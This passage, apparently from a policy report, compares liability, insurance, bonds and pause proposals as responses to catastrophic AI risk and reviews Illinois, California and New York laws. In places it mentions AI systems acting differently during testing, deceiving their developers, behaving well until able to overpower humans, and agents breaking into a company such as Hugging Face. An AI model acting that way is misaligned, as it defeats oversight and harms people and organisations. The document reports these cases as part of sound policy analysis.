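An oil company that goes bankrupt can leave behind unplugged wells, which may leak methane and brine. By 2001, Texas risked having to deal with the wells and their pollution itself, according to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2001). The legislature passed a law that year requiring every operator to post a bond or other financial security, starting in March 2002.

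In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), the economist Judson Boomhower describes how the new requirement reduced companies' ability to avoid liability through bankruptcy. Each operator had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence. The state regulator, the Railroad Commission, had assigned the renewal months, so operators couldn't choose when the rule would apply to them. Boomhower could therefore compare the output of operators that had already posted bonds with that of similar operators that didn't yet have to.

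The figures in the table come from the *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*. The first three rows compare the year before March 2002 with the year after.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth of operators leaving the industry | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Largest fifth leaving | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| All operators leaving | 9.2% | 14.9% |
| Wells abandoned by departing operators, per month | About 16 | About 3 |

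Departures dropped to 5.5% the following year, which suggests the rule pushed out one group of weak companies and did not cause a lasting decline. The smallest operators had begun leaving faster the year before the rule took effect, perhaps because the legislature had already passed it.

Output fell by about 5% among the smallest 80% of operators when they became subject to the rule. Boomhower found no measurable drop at licence renewal in the three years before or after, so renewal itself probably wasn't the cause. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

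After drillers had to insure, their violations of environmental rules fell by about 23%. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) shows that violations of rules protecting water fell clearly among small drillers but did not change meaningfully among large ones. Some small drillers improved their practices, but many cut production, and those with the worst records left the market.

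Requiring bonds didn't stop companies from abandoning wells. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* found that in 11 of 13 states, bonds were too small to cover the average cost of plugging an abandoned well. During the pandemic, 31 companies worth more than $50 billion filed for bankruptcy in Texas in a single year and left another wave of abandoned wells, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies’ Parting Gift*. Texas Public Radio's *Texas bill aims to prevent more orphan wells* reported that taxpayers were still paying for such wells in 2025. The bond requirement also burdened small companies that meant to clean up their wells. In 2003, supporters of a bill to relax it complained that many small producers couldn't get a bond at a reasonable price, according to the Texas House Research Organization.

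Boomhower's findings fit Shavell's theory of judgment-proof firms. Small operators, which could most easily have left others to pay their costs, changed their behaviour most. Frontier AI developers are more like the largest operators, which hardly reacted. Four-fifths of the Texas companies had revenues below about $1.05 million a year, so a similar rule for AI might constrain small start-ups more than the companies that build the most capable models.

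The harm in Texas was also common enough that anyone could see it fall, from 16 abandoned wells a month to three. If a bond cut the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe by the same proportion, from 1% to about 0.2%, decades might pass before accident records showed any difference.

### Cyber insurance

In 2002, California passed the first American law requiring companies to tell people when their personal data was stolen. Many of those people sued, and companies bought insurance to cover the cost. In October 2012, the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the market for this insurance. Officials hoped insurers would find out which precautions worked and offer discounts for them, much as fire insurers do for sprinklers.

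In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, and Josephine Wolff, who teaches cybersecurity policy at Tufts University's Fletcher School, argue that this largely failed. They explain that insurers lacked good data, partly because companies kept many break-ins secret. Attackers also changed their methods, so old claims did not predict new ones well. A surge in ransomware, which locks a victim's files until it pays, surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled.

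Insurers, who relied mostly on long questionnaires, also struggled to tell careful companies from careless ones. A company could truthfully say that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password, and still have forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, add that insurers avoided more intrusive checks for fear of losing clients to competitors. Even after a break-in, an insurer might not learn which safeguards had failed, because the lawyers it supplied sometimes kept that information out of the record in case of a lawsuit.

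Most insurers therefore set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. If an AI insurer did the same and charged 0.1% of revenue, a developer with revenue of $10 billion would pay $10 million a year. Its premium wouldn't change even if it spent $2 million on a safeguard that halved its expected claims.

Trout replies that even crude premiums rise as a company does more business, so they can discourage developers from expanding too fast. But in the same example, doubling revenue from $10 billion to $20 billion would add only $10 million to the premium. The premium would have to be far higher to slow a developer's expansion.

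He also argues that cyber insurers have improved. Some now scan clients' systems continuously, and insurers broadly agree on requiring certain protections, including multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press's *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard.

Insurers have usually predicted their total losses well, too. Two worldwide cyberattacks in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $3 billion in insured losses, but American cyber insurers' losses came to only 32.4% of their premiums that year. Trout attributes the later surge in claims to the pandemic. But an insurer can profit without making its clients more secure if it charges enough on average. Neither side has a comparison like Boomhower's to show how secure these companies would have been without insurance.

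Trout replies more broadly that routine cyber losses are a poor guide to rare catastrophes, which insurers have to study in advance and press their clients to prevent, as nuclear insurers do.

But cyber insurers also faced possible catastrophes, because a flaw in Windows or in Amazon's cloud service could hit thousands of their clients at once. Many responded by refusing to cover attacks by foreign states or on critical infrastructure, and by limiting how much cover they sold. AI insurance seems to be going the same way. By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from business policies, according to a news report cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Trout's argument therefore depends on the law he proposes, which would stop insurers from excluding catastrophes.

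Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests instead of waiting for insurers to act. Trout also supports reporting requirements because insurers need the data and because companies that can't hide an incident have more reason to prevent the next one. Congress didn't pass a general reporting law for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure until 2022, twenty years after California's law.

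### A Price-Anderson Act for AI

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposed adapting the nuclear scheme to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, or whether they involved critical infrastructure or weapons of mass destruction. Developers would have strict, exclusive and limited liability for these events and would have to insure against it.

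Strict liability would still let the developer argue that a victim had wrongfully caused the accident or had failed to limit the damage.

Under exclusive liability, only the developer would have to pay, not its cloud provider or the business using the model. Suppose an insurer is willing to lose $15 billion in one accident. It might sell each company $5 billion of cover if all three could be liable, but it could offer the developer the full $15 billion if only the developer could be. But the business using the model would have less reason to be careful. Trout thinks this will matter less as models become more autonomous and their users have less control over them.

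The cap on developers' liability is the most doubtful part of the plan. Trout wanted a cap well above what developers could pay, and he thought that one much higher than, say, $200 billion would shrink the industry without making developers more careful. But Anthropic's cash, short-term investments and share sales now come to about $237 billion, so a $200 billion cap could reduce what some developers stand to lose.

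Under the invented formula from the earlier $10 trillion example, a developer with $500 billion has a 1-in-25,000 chance of causing a catastrophe if victims' lawsuits succeed half the time. Capping its liability at $200 billion raises that chance to 1 in 10,000. If strict and exclusive liability also made every lawsuit succeed, the chance would fall to 1 in 20,000.

The formula also casts doubt on Trout's reason for the cap. If the developer had to take the full $10 trillion into account instead of $200 billion, it would spend only about 40% more on care ($138 million instead of $99 million), but the risk would be 50 times lower. The cap could therefore do great harm even if removing it would raise safety spending as little as Trout expects.

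Insurers also couldn't cover anything close to $200 billion. By December 2025, Trout was suggesting a minimum of about $2 billion per developer, and even that much coverage might be hard to find. Insurers told him they might charge 6% to 10% of the policy limit each year for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe coverage, compared with about 0.2% for a one-reactor nuclear site. If developers wouldn't form a mutual, he would threaten to make insurers create a joint pool like American Nuclear Insurers.

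### Where the comparison with reactors fails

Nuclear engineers understand reactor physics well enough to trace how a failed pump could overheat the core and release radiation. Nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI model's training leads to dangerous behaviour. But Trout points out that testers can attack a working AI model cheaply, whereas nobody can melt down a power plant as a test. Such attacks are less useful if a model behaves differently during testing.

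A reactor accident is also more limited in size, because it begins with a known amount of fuel at a known site. The $16.3 billion available under Price-Anderson would cover 18% of a $90 billion accident, but only 0.16% of the $10 trillion in damages for a million deaths. An industry pool might collect very little if a catastrophe led governments to shut down advanced AI, as Japan had shut down all its reactors by May 2012.

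Reactors change slowly, and many run for decades, but new designs can still fit badly into the old rules. The company NuScale has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors in one pool of water. Because each reactor is below 100 megawatts, none of them has to join the industry pool, and one policy of up to $74 million could cover all six. AI developers, by contrast, may release several new models in a year. Trout thinks this speed is a better reason for concern than the shortage of data on past losses, because old losses may not predict future ones and lasting safeguards may be hard to find.

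Finally, nuclear insurers work alongside an agency that can refuse a licence. That power also helps the industry's own inspectors. When one utility ignored their warnings, the inspectors shared them with its board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. No American agency licenses frontier AI models. If an insurer refused to cover a developer it considered unsafe, the developer could carry on unless the law made insurance a condition of operating and gave someone the power to enforce it.

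## Why do pause advocates doubt that liability is enough?

Many people who want governments to pause AI development also want developers to pay for the harm they cause. The Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 petition for a six-month moratorium, now also campaigns for strict liability. Its *Strict Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026) compares frontier AI to blasting and storing explosives, which stay dangerous even with safeguards. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) would make developers liable for crimes that people commit with their systems, and lists this among the measures that would slow development.

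Pause advocates doubt that liability can be the main protection against catastrophic AI risks. PauseAI's central demand is a treaty that would require developers to get approval for large training runs from an international agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nobody could train a general AI system more powerful than GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, until its safety could be guaranteed. Developers have trained many systems above that limit since PauseAI published this version of its proposal in October 2024, so the treaty would now need a higher limit or rules for systems already in use.

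Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, want something similar. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) draws on their work and proposes an international body that would enforce a ban on large-scale training and restrict AI research. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

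### No court and no second try

Pause advocates' simplest objection is that nobody can sue after human extinction. The Common Dreams essay on limited liability, published in October 2026, extends this point to every financial safeguard. Insurance, bonds, capital requirements and compensation funds all work only if money can make up for the harm afterwards. The essay concludes that for existential harm, "the only instrument that works is regulation before the fact".

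The same essay still calls for enforceable liability, and for insurance and compensation funds "scaled to plausible harms". It also suggests making directors personally liable if they override safety findings, with no cover from the company or its insurers. These demands are consistent if licences are meant to prevent the worst disasters and the money is meant to compensate for lesser ones.

Developers would die in an extinction too, so they have some reason to be careful. Weil told Filan that this isn't enough, because people don't give their own death as much weight as the loss of eight billion lives and all future civilisation. Governments often end up paying for ordinary disasters, so they can save money by preventing them. They have no such financial reason to prevent an existential catastrophe because, as Trout (2024) points out, they too would be judgment-proof (unable to pay for the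 damage).

Yudkowsky also argues that humanity may have to get superintelligence right on the first critical try. People can correct a weak system after it fails, but they might not get the chance with a system able to overpower everyone. Liability normally depends on making corrections after failures. Courts decide what counts as reasonable care once an accident has happened, and insurers revise their prices after claims. Texas, for example, made all its oil companies post bonds only after some had gone bankrupt and left wells unplugged.

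The argument also counts against ordinary safety standards, because a regulator that required the wrong test would learn of its mistake only from the catastrophe, too late to try again. This is why pause advocates want to stop development until someone knows how to make such systems safe, rather than just tighten the rules for building them. PauseAI accepts that the problem may be unsolvable, in which case it would never allow anyone to train such systems.

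Developers can still learn from the failures of weaker systems, as OpenAI did after its agents attacked Hugging Face, but it is disputed whether those lessons will hold for stronger ones. If a system behaves well until it can overpower humans, nobody will have a smaller failure to learn from. Weil has conceded that damages for near misses wouldn't work well in that case either, but he isn't sure that any politically viable policy would significantly reduce the risks from such systems, and that doubt would apply to a pause too.

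### Founders, delays and foreign rivals

Suppose a founder sees a 90% chance that his project will make him the richest person in history and a 10% chance that it will kill everyone. He doesn't expect to pay damages in either case. Doubling the damages or threatening him with bankruptcy wouldn't change his calculation. Liability affects him only if he considers a third outcome possible, a disaster that leaves people alive to sue. Compulsory insurance could help, because he would have to persuade an insurer who does take that outcome seriously.

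Other founders may fear the technology and build it anyway. Lawfare quotes Elon Musk, who says he held back on AI and humanoid robots because he didn't want to "make Terminator real". He then decided they were coming with or without him, and that he would "rather be a participant". Larger damages wouldn't change his belief that somebody else will build them.

Lawsuits are also slow. To a developer that can earn 10% a year on its money, a $10 billion payment due in seven years is equivalent to paying about $5.1 billion today, unless the court adds interest. During those seven years, the developer might release a dozen more systems. Weil argues that the threat of paying can still influence a company long before any judgment, but this works only if the company knows roughly what the courts will decide, and few courts have ruled on harm from AI agents.

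Finally, an American court can do little to a foreign developer with no assets in the United States. If liability leads American companies to spend an extra year on safety and foreign companies don't, the foreign companies may release dangerous systems first. PauseAI sees the same difficulty with its own plan. It wants the United States to pause immediately, but doesn't expect any country to give up its competitive advantage for long unless others stop too.

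### A catastrophe that doesn't slow the race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses game theory to argue that even the risk of a terrible disaster may not slow a race. In his model, two rivals are competing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do all the mental work that people can. The first to deploy it takes the whole prize if the system is safe. If it isn't, both rivals suffer the same catastrophe, whoever deployed it.

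Let V be the value of the prize, π the chance that the system is safe, D the loss that each side suffers in a catastrophe, and I the cost of deployment. The side that deploys first expects:

πV − (1 − π)D − I

The side that waits while its rival deploys gets none of the prize and pays none of the cost, but it still faces the catastrophe. It expects:

−(1 − π)D

A side deciding whether to go first compares these two amounts. The catastrophe term appears in both, so it cancels out regardless of the size of D, and going first is better whenever πV is greater than I.

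The figures below are invented to illustrate the formulas. The prize is $1 trillion, deployment costs $80 billion, and the system has an 80% chance of being safe.

| | Each side would lose $5 trillion | Each side would lose $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected result of deploying first | −$280 billion | −$1.28 trillion |
| Expected result of waiting while the rival deploys | −$1 trillion | −$2 trillion |
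| Advantage of going first | $720 billion | $720 billion |
| Smallest prize worth racing for | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Smallest prize at which the first side expects to gain | $1.35 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| Smallest prize that justifies the risk to both sides | $2.6 trillion | $5.1 trillion |

If a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion, each side will race for any prize above $100 billion, even though the winner should expect to lose money unless the prize exceeds $1.35 trillion. Tan calls the range between these amounts the "suicide region". Doubling the cost of the catastrophe raises the region's upper limit to $2.6 trillion but leaves the $100 billion threshold unchanged. A worse catastrophe therefore makes the race more irrational from everyone's point of view but doesn't slow it.

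Tan then makes the side that deploys an unsafe system pay an extra private liability, P. Its rival doesn't have to pay P, so this term doesn't cancel. The smallest prize worth racing for becomes:

(I + (1 − π)P) / π

P must equal 2D to make each side wait until the prize justifies the risk to both. In the first column of the table, that is $10 trillion.

The payment has to be doubled to cover both sides' losses. Under ordinary strict liability, the first side would bear its own $5 trillion loss and pay its rival the other $5 trillion. But a side that expects its rival to deploy thinks it will face its own loss anyway, so that loss doesn't deter it.

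Tan concedes that no company or government is wealthy enough to put up that much money. He still thinks smaller amounts would help, particularly against disasters that people would survive. In the example, a liability of $500 billion raises the smallest prize worth racing for from $100 billion to $225 billion, still far below $2.6 trillion. He also warns that a company might consider the lost money a reasonable price for total dominance, as the founder in the earlier example might.

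Under his version of liability, a developer would deposit money in an escrow account or a catastrophe bond before deployment, rather than face a lawsuit. The developer would forfeit the deposit for deploying a system without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. In his formula, however, the developer loses P only if the system turns out to be unsafe. If the developer were certain to lose the deposit for an uncertified release, $2 trillion would have the same effect as $10 trillion does in the formula, but that is still four times what a developer with $500 billion owns.

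Tying the deposit to a certificate also means that a developer could be penalized for breaking a rule before any harm occurs. A developer with a certificate would never lose its deposit, so safety would depend on whether the certifier had judged the system correctly. Tan's solution to the weakness of liability therefore needs a regulator, or someone doing the same job.

### How much depends on the assumptions

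The most important assumption is that waiting doesn't stop the rival. If both sides could hold back together, each would expect to lose nothing by waiting, and neither would accept an expected loss of $280 billion to deploy. Tan himself contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a side that doesn't strike first survives, so a more destructive war makes both sides more cautious. He also cites a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which modelled the choice before a race begins and found that mutual restraint can last if the harm from an AGI that its makers can't control is greater than the advantage of going first.

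A pause would be meant to return both sides to that earlier position. Tan doubts that voluntary agreements could do this, because they wouldn't change the prize or the losses. Monitoring would help while both sides were far from AGI, since each could see that the other wasn't about to win. But a side that saw its rival close to finishing might rush out an unsafe system, so he would combine monitoring with an agreement to share the prize. In the example, the loser would have to receive about 48% of the prize before either side waited as long as it should. A 10% share would raise the smallest prize worth racing for from $100 billion to only $125 billion.

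The model also assumes that both sides are equally likely to build a safe system, and the loss from a catastrophe, D, cancels out only when they seem equally safe. Suppose one side believes its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. Its advantage from going first rises from $720 billion to $1.22 trillion, because it now sees winning as a way to prevent a catastrophe. A larger D strengthens this motive, so the people most afraid of disaster may race hardest. If a side instead gives its rival a 90% chance of building a safe system, doubling the loss to $10 trillion makes it better off waiting.

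Tan's players are sovereign states, specifically the United States and China. No court could make either of them pay trillions of dollars, whereas American companies racing each other would all face the same courts. He expects the catastrophe to cancel out with more than two players too, but the liability would have to grow. With five racers who would each lose $5 trillion, P would have to be $25 trillion. That still leaves out losses to people who aren't in the race, so the right amount is the whole loss to the world, which is twice each player's loss only when there are two players and no other victims.

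The model fits smaller disasters less well. If a developer's agents damaged a power grid, that developer might go bankrupt while its rivals carried on, so it would already have a reason to avoid the accident, and liability would add to it. Tan's result applies most clearly to a catastrophe that ruins everyone equally, which is also the kind that courts can do least about.

### Replies from the supporters of liability

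Supporters of liability answer the point about extinction by noting that any deterrent effect from the threat of a lawsuit comes before the disaster. Weil's near-miss damages, which he defends in a commentary for LawAI, rely on this. Tan argues that a developer can't tell in advance whether a flaw in its system would cause a survivable disaster or a fatal one, so a penalty that makes it fix the flaw would reduce both risks. This argument and Trout's similar one for insurance both depend on the two kinds of disaster having the same cause.

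A high enough price could also stop a dangerous project without a ban, as Soares (2023), a leading pause advocate, argues in *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*. He notes that an insurer would sell cover against extinction for almost nothing, because it would never have to pay a claim. He would therefore have developers pay everyone they endanger in advance for permission to take the risk. A developer that couldn't afford the payment would have to stop. Soares considers it a form of theft to take such a risk with other people's lives without paying for it.

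Readers of his post soon saw that the price would be hard to set. One used a forecast of a 0.38% chance that AI would cause an apocalypse before 2100, valued the world at 20 years of its economic output, and got a charge of about $100 billion a year for the whole industry. The largest companies might be able to pay that between them. With a 10% chance of catastrophe, the same method would give a charge of about $2.6 trillion a year, which would shut the industry down. The commenter also worried that the charge could block a project with a 0.38% chance of destroying the world and a 99% chance of creating a utopia. Another pointed out that somebody would have to decide how dangerous each project was, and could abuse that power.

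Soares replied that he was stating a principle and didn't mean it as a workable policy. He still advocates a worldwide shutdown enforced by states, though he doesn't expect it to succeed. His reason is that states have managed to cooperate over nuclear weapons, while he knows of no institution that could bill AI companies for the risk of extinction.

Yudkowsky has also allowed that liability might help. *Foom Liability* includes his remark about Hanson's formula for extra damages: "If this liability regime were enforced worldwide, I could see it actually helping." Worldwide enforcement would be hard to achieve, but a pause requires it too. Scher acknowledges that inspectors would find it hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. PauseAI warns that a badly designed pause could backfire, and it expects enforcement to become harder as training gets cheaper. It suggests that governments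 might eventually have to limit the publication of training methods and the development of faster computers.

Common Dreams notes that a handful of factories make the most advanced chips and that frontier training needs huge data centres, so inspectors enforcing a pause would at least know where to look. Worldwide liability, by contrast, would need courts in every country to make their own leading companies pay foreign victims. Even a modest insurance requirement, such as the $10 billion to $100 billion that McCluskey suggested, would fail if some governments accepted worthless policies. However, liability in one country can make its developers safer whatever other countries do, while a pause in one country may just let developers elsewhere take the lead.

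Hanson prefers policies that help a lot if the danger is great and cost little if it is small, because he doesn't want the choice to depend on anyone's estimate of the risk, including his own. A pause would cost a lot even if the danger is small. Suppose a one-year pause would forgo $1 trillion of benefits. At $10 million per life, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is an expected loss of $80 billion, so the pause would cost more than it saved even if it removed the danger entirely. If the chance were one in 1,000, the expected loss would be $80 trillion, and the pause would break even if it removed one-eightieth of the danger.

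Liability passes Hanson's test better when the danger is small than when it is large. A developer that rarely harms anyone rarely pays damages, but no developer can pay more than it owns, however much harm it causes.

Tan thinks it is better to wait too long than not long enough, since people can recover the economic gains from AI later. But a pause could also delay a cure by a year, and patients who die in that year can't benefit from it later. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a compromise in which countries would agree in advance to pause only if AI safety institutes found the risks unacceptable. Little would be lost if the danger stayed low, but the institutes would have to recognise the danger in time, with no second try.

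### Developers who ask to slow down

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to advance their models' capabilities more slowly. According to Common Dreams, he has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Sam Altman said he agreed and OpenAI would match that commitment, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

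These statements support the pause advocates' claim that developers don't feel free to slow down alone. We would also expect them from Tan's model. Raising the chance of catastrophe in the example from 20% to 25% would reduce the advantage of going first only from $720 billion to $670 billion. A chief executive could sincerely believe in that danger and still keep racing while asking for everyone to slow down together. The executive might also have a selfish reason to ask, since a general slowdown would help the leading companies stay ahead.

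An essay in Common Dreams warns that Anthropic's computing contracts would also discourage it from pausing, even if its own safety researchers recommended a pause. Before its share sale, the company had reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of which it couldn't cancel. If it stopped training new models, it would still owe roughly $414 billion unless it could resell the capacity. The essay adds that millions of new shareholders would have reason to oppose a pause too. It therefore calls for a federal licence that would let officials stop training whatever a company's contracts said.

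The essay compares the race with other collective problems that governments have solved through law and inspection, such as the spread of nuclear weapons. But after meeting President Xi Jinping in September, President Trump agreed only to a channel for reporting AI incidents. "When you're leading," he said, "you don't open it up to each other."

A supporter of liability could instead take the developers' calls to slow down as evidence that present law gives them too little reason to do so by themselves. Amodei and Altman run companies that have never faced strict liability for a catastrophe, compulsory insurance against one, or damages for a near miss. Their calls don't show how they would behave if each release could cost them most of what they own, at least in a race where their main rivals could be sued in the same courts.

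## How do current laws combine rules and lawsuits?

A quarry firm that breaks a safety rule may face both a fine and a lawsuit. The law must determine whether the breach proves that the firm was careless, and whether a firm that obeyed every rule can still be held liable. The answers decide whether regulation and liability reinforce each other or one replaces the other.

### Breaking a rule and obeying one

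Most American courts treat an unexcused breach of a safety regulation as negligence, a rule called "negligence per se". De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci explain that the regulation must be specific and must aim to protect people like the victim from the kind of harm they suffered. Suppose a regulation requires a firm to sound a siren before each blast so that people can take cover. If the firm forgets the siren, a villager hit by a rock can rely on the breach to prove negligence, but a farmer whose barn cracks from the vibration can't, because the siren wasn't meant to protect barns. Some American courts treat a breach only as evidence of negligence, and German courts let the injurer try to show that it was careful anyway.

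Complying with a regulation is usually only evidence of reasonable care. Under Congress's car safety law, for example, a carmaker that meets a federal standard can still be liable. Some scholars in the 1980s wanted compliance to fully protect companies from liability, because they thought regulators were better than courts at deciding how much risk is acceptable.

A legislature can combine rules and lawsuits by creating a compliance defence, often called a safe harbour. In 2018, for example, Ohio gave companies that follow a recognised cybersecurity framework a defence against claims that poor security led to a data breach.

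A legislature that makes compliance with its rules a complete defence to lawsuits needs to tighten those rules at the same time, as Shavell's numerical example shows. When firms own $70,000 and face a 65% chance of suit, the best standard to use alongside liability is $76 of care, and the average cost is $96.04 per firm. If the legislature keeps this standard but protects every firm that meets it from lawsuits, no firm has a reason to spend more than $76, so the dangerous ones cut back. By Shavell's formulas, the average cost rises to $103.52. The standard is now too low, because it was set on the assumption that the threat of lawsuits would lead dangerous firms to take more care. Raising it to $86.12 would bring the average cost back down to $96.12.

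### When federal law displaces state lawsuits

American tort law is mostly state law, which Congress can override. Lawyers call this preemption. In 1996, a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during a heart procedure. He and his wife sued the manufacturer, Medtronic, under New York law. But the Food and Drug Administration had approved the catheter, and a statute barred states from adding to federal requirements for such devices.

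In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the statute also blocked the couple's lawsuit, because a verdict against the approved design would amount to an extra state requirement. Patients can still sue a manufacturer that breaks the federal rules. If the manufacturer obeys them, a jury can't overrule the agency's approval of the design, even if it thinks another design would have been safer.

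A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a patient sue over a drug's warning label even though the same agency had approved it, because Congress had not displaced lawsuits over drugs. The wording of a federal AI law could therefore decide whether victims keep their claims, but a clause preserving lawsuits doesn't always protect them. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court blocked a claim over a missing airbag even though the car safety law had such a clause. Regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints, and the lawsuit would have taken that choice away.

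### Three states with similar rules

California passed the first state law on catastrophic risks from frontier AI, SB 53, in September 2025, and New York followed with the RAISE Act. Illinois became the third state when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one template.

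The laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They cover risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and reduce these risks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model.

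| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits in January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
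| New right for victims to sue | No | No | No |
| Compulsory insurance | No | No | No |

The other two states have no equivalent to Illinois's audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer has met its duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. Nobody has to certify that a model is safe, so a developer with a weak framework could pass the audit.

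The penalties are small for companies of this size. If skipping a promised test let a developer release a model a week early and earn an extra $50 million, a $3 million penalty wouldn't deter it, even if the state was certain to find out. Bad publicity or the threat of a lawsuit might deter it.

Only the state attorney general can seek the penalties. The engrossed text of SB 315, an earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, creates no private right to sue over violations but preserves people's existing rights and remedies. Victims could therefore still bring an ordinary negligence claim and use a violation as evidence. For example, a developer might promise in its framework to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. If the developer skipped the test and a terrorist then used the model to build such a weapon,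 the omission would help the victims' families show that the developer was careless.

The families might have more trouble claiming negligence per se, which requires a specific rule, because the Act leaves each developer to write most of its own safety rules. A developer that promised ten tests and ran nine could look worse in court than one that promised only five, which gives developers a reason to promise less.

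Illinois's reporting rules may also help victims less than they appear to. Incident reports go to state officials, and the Act exempts these reports from freedom-of-information requests. The public will see audit reports, but developers may remove trade secrets and security details first.

Some serious incidents may not require a report. California's SB 53 didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California in August 2026 to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. Illinois's law has a similar gap. It counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if this causes death or bodily injury, although developers must also report some cases in which a model deceives them. An agent that broke into a company and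 stole its data without hurting anyone might fall outside both categories.

### OpenAI and the Illinois liability shield

Illinois lawmakers also considered a bill that would have protected developers from lawsuits over catastrophes. Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444 on 4 February 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026). The bill covered "critical harms", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI system acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

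The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill, would shield a developer from liability for catastrophic harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its tests. The bill set no minimum level of safety and allowed developers to redact trade secrets.

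A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements in the EU's code of practice, or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models. OpenAI agreed to sign the EU code in 2025, so it might have qualified with little extra work.

The threshold would have created an odd incentive. At $10 million per death, a careless developer could owe $990 million if its model killed 99 people, but would owe nothing if it killed 100 in one of the ways the bill covered. The shield would also have removed liability for many disasters that a rich developer could pay for. Damages for 100 deaths would be about $1 billion, less than 1% of Anthropic's cash and short-term investments.

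OpenAI backed the bill in April 2026, and Anthropic opposed it. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes an Anthropic official who called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Law professor Anat Lior said the law doesn't usually require proof of intent or recklessness to hold companies liable for harm from highly dangerous activities. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". OpenAI argued that the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

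OpenAI changed its position in May, as Miller (2026) reported in *It's just a bill*. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI wrote to the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said OpenAI had supported the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence about the safe harbor for approval.

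Her explanation is hard to reconcile with the text of the bill. SB 3444 required publication only from developers who wanted the shield, so without the shield it would have given them almost no reason to publish.

OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed SB 315. On 22 May, the Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee, the last action BillTrack50 (2026) lists. SB 315 began as SB 3261, which would have made developers liable if their models killed or injured a child or caused severe emotional distress. The duties in SB 315 don't include that liability, so Illinois enacted neither the liability shield for catastrophes nor the new liability for harm to children.

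### California's auditors

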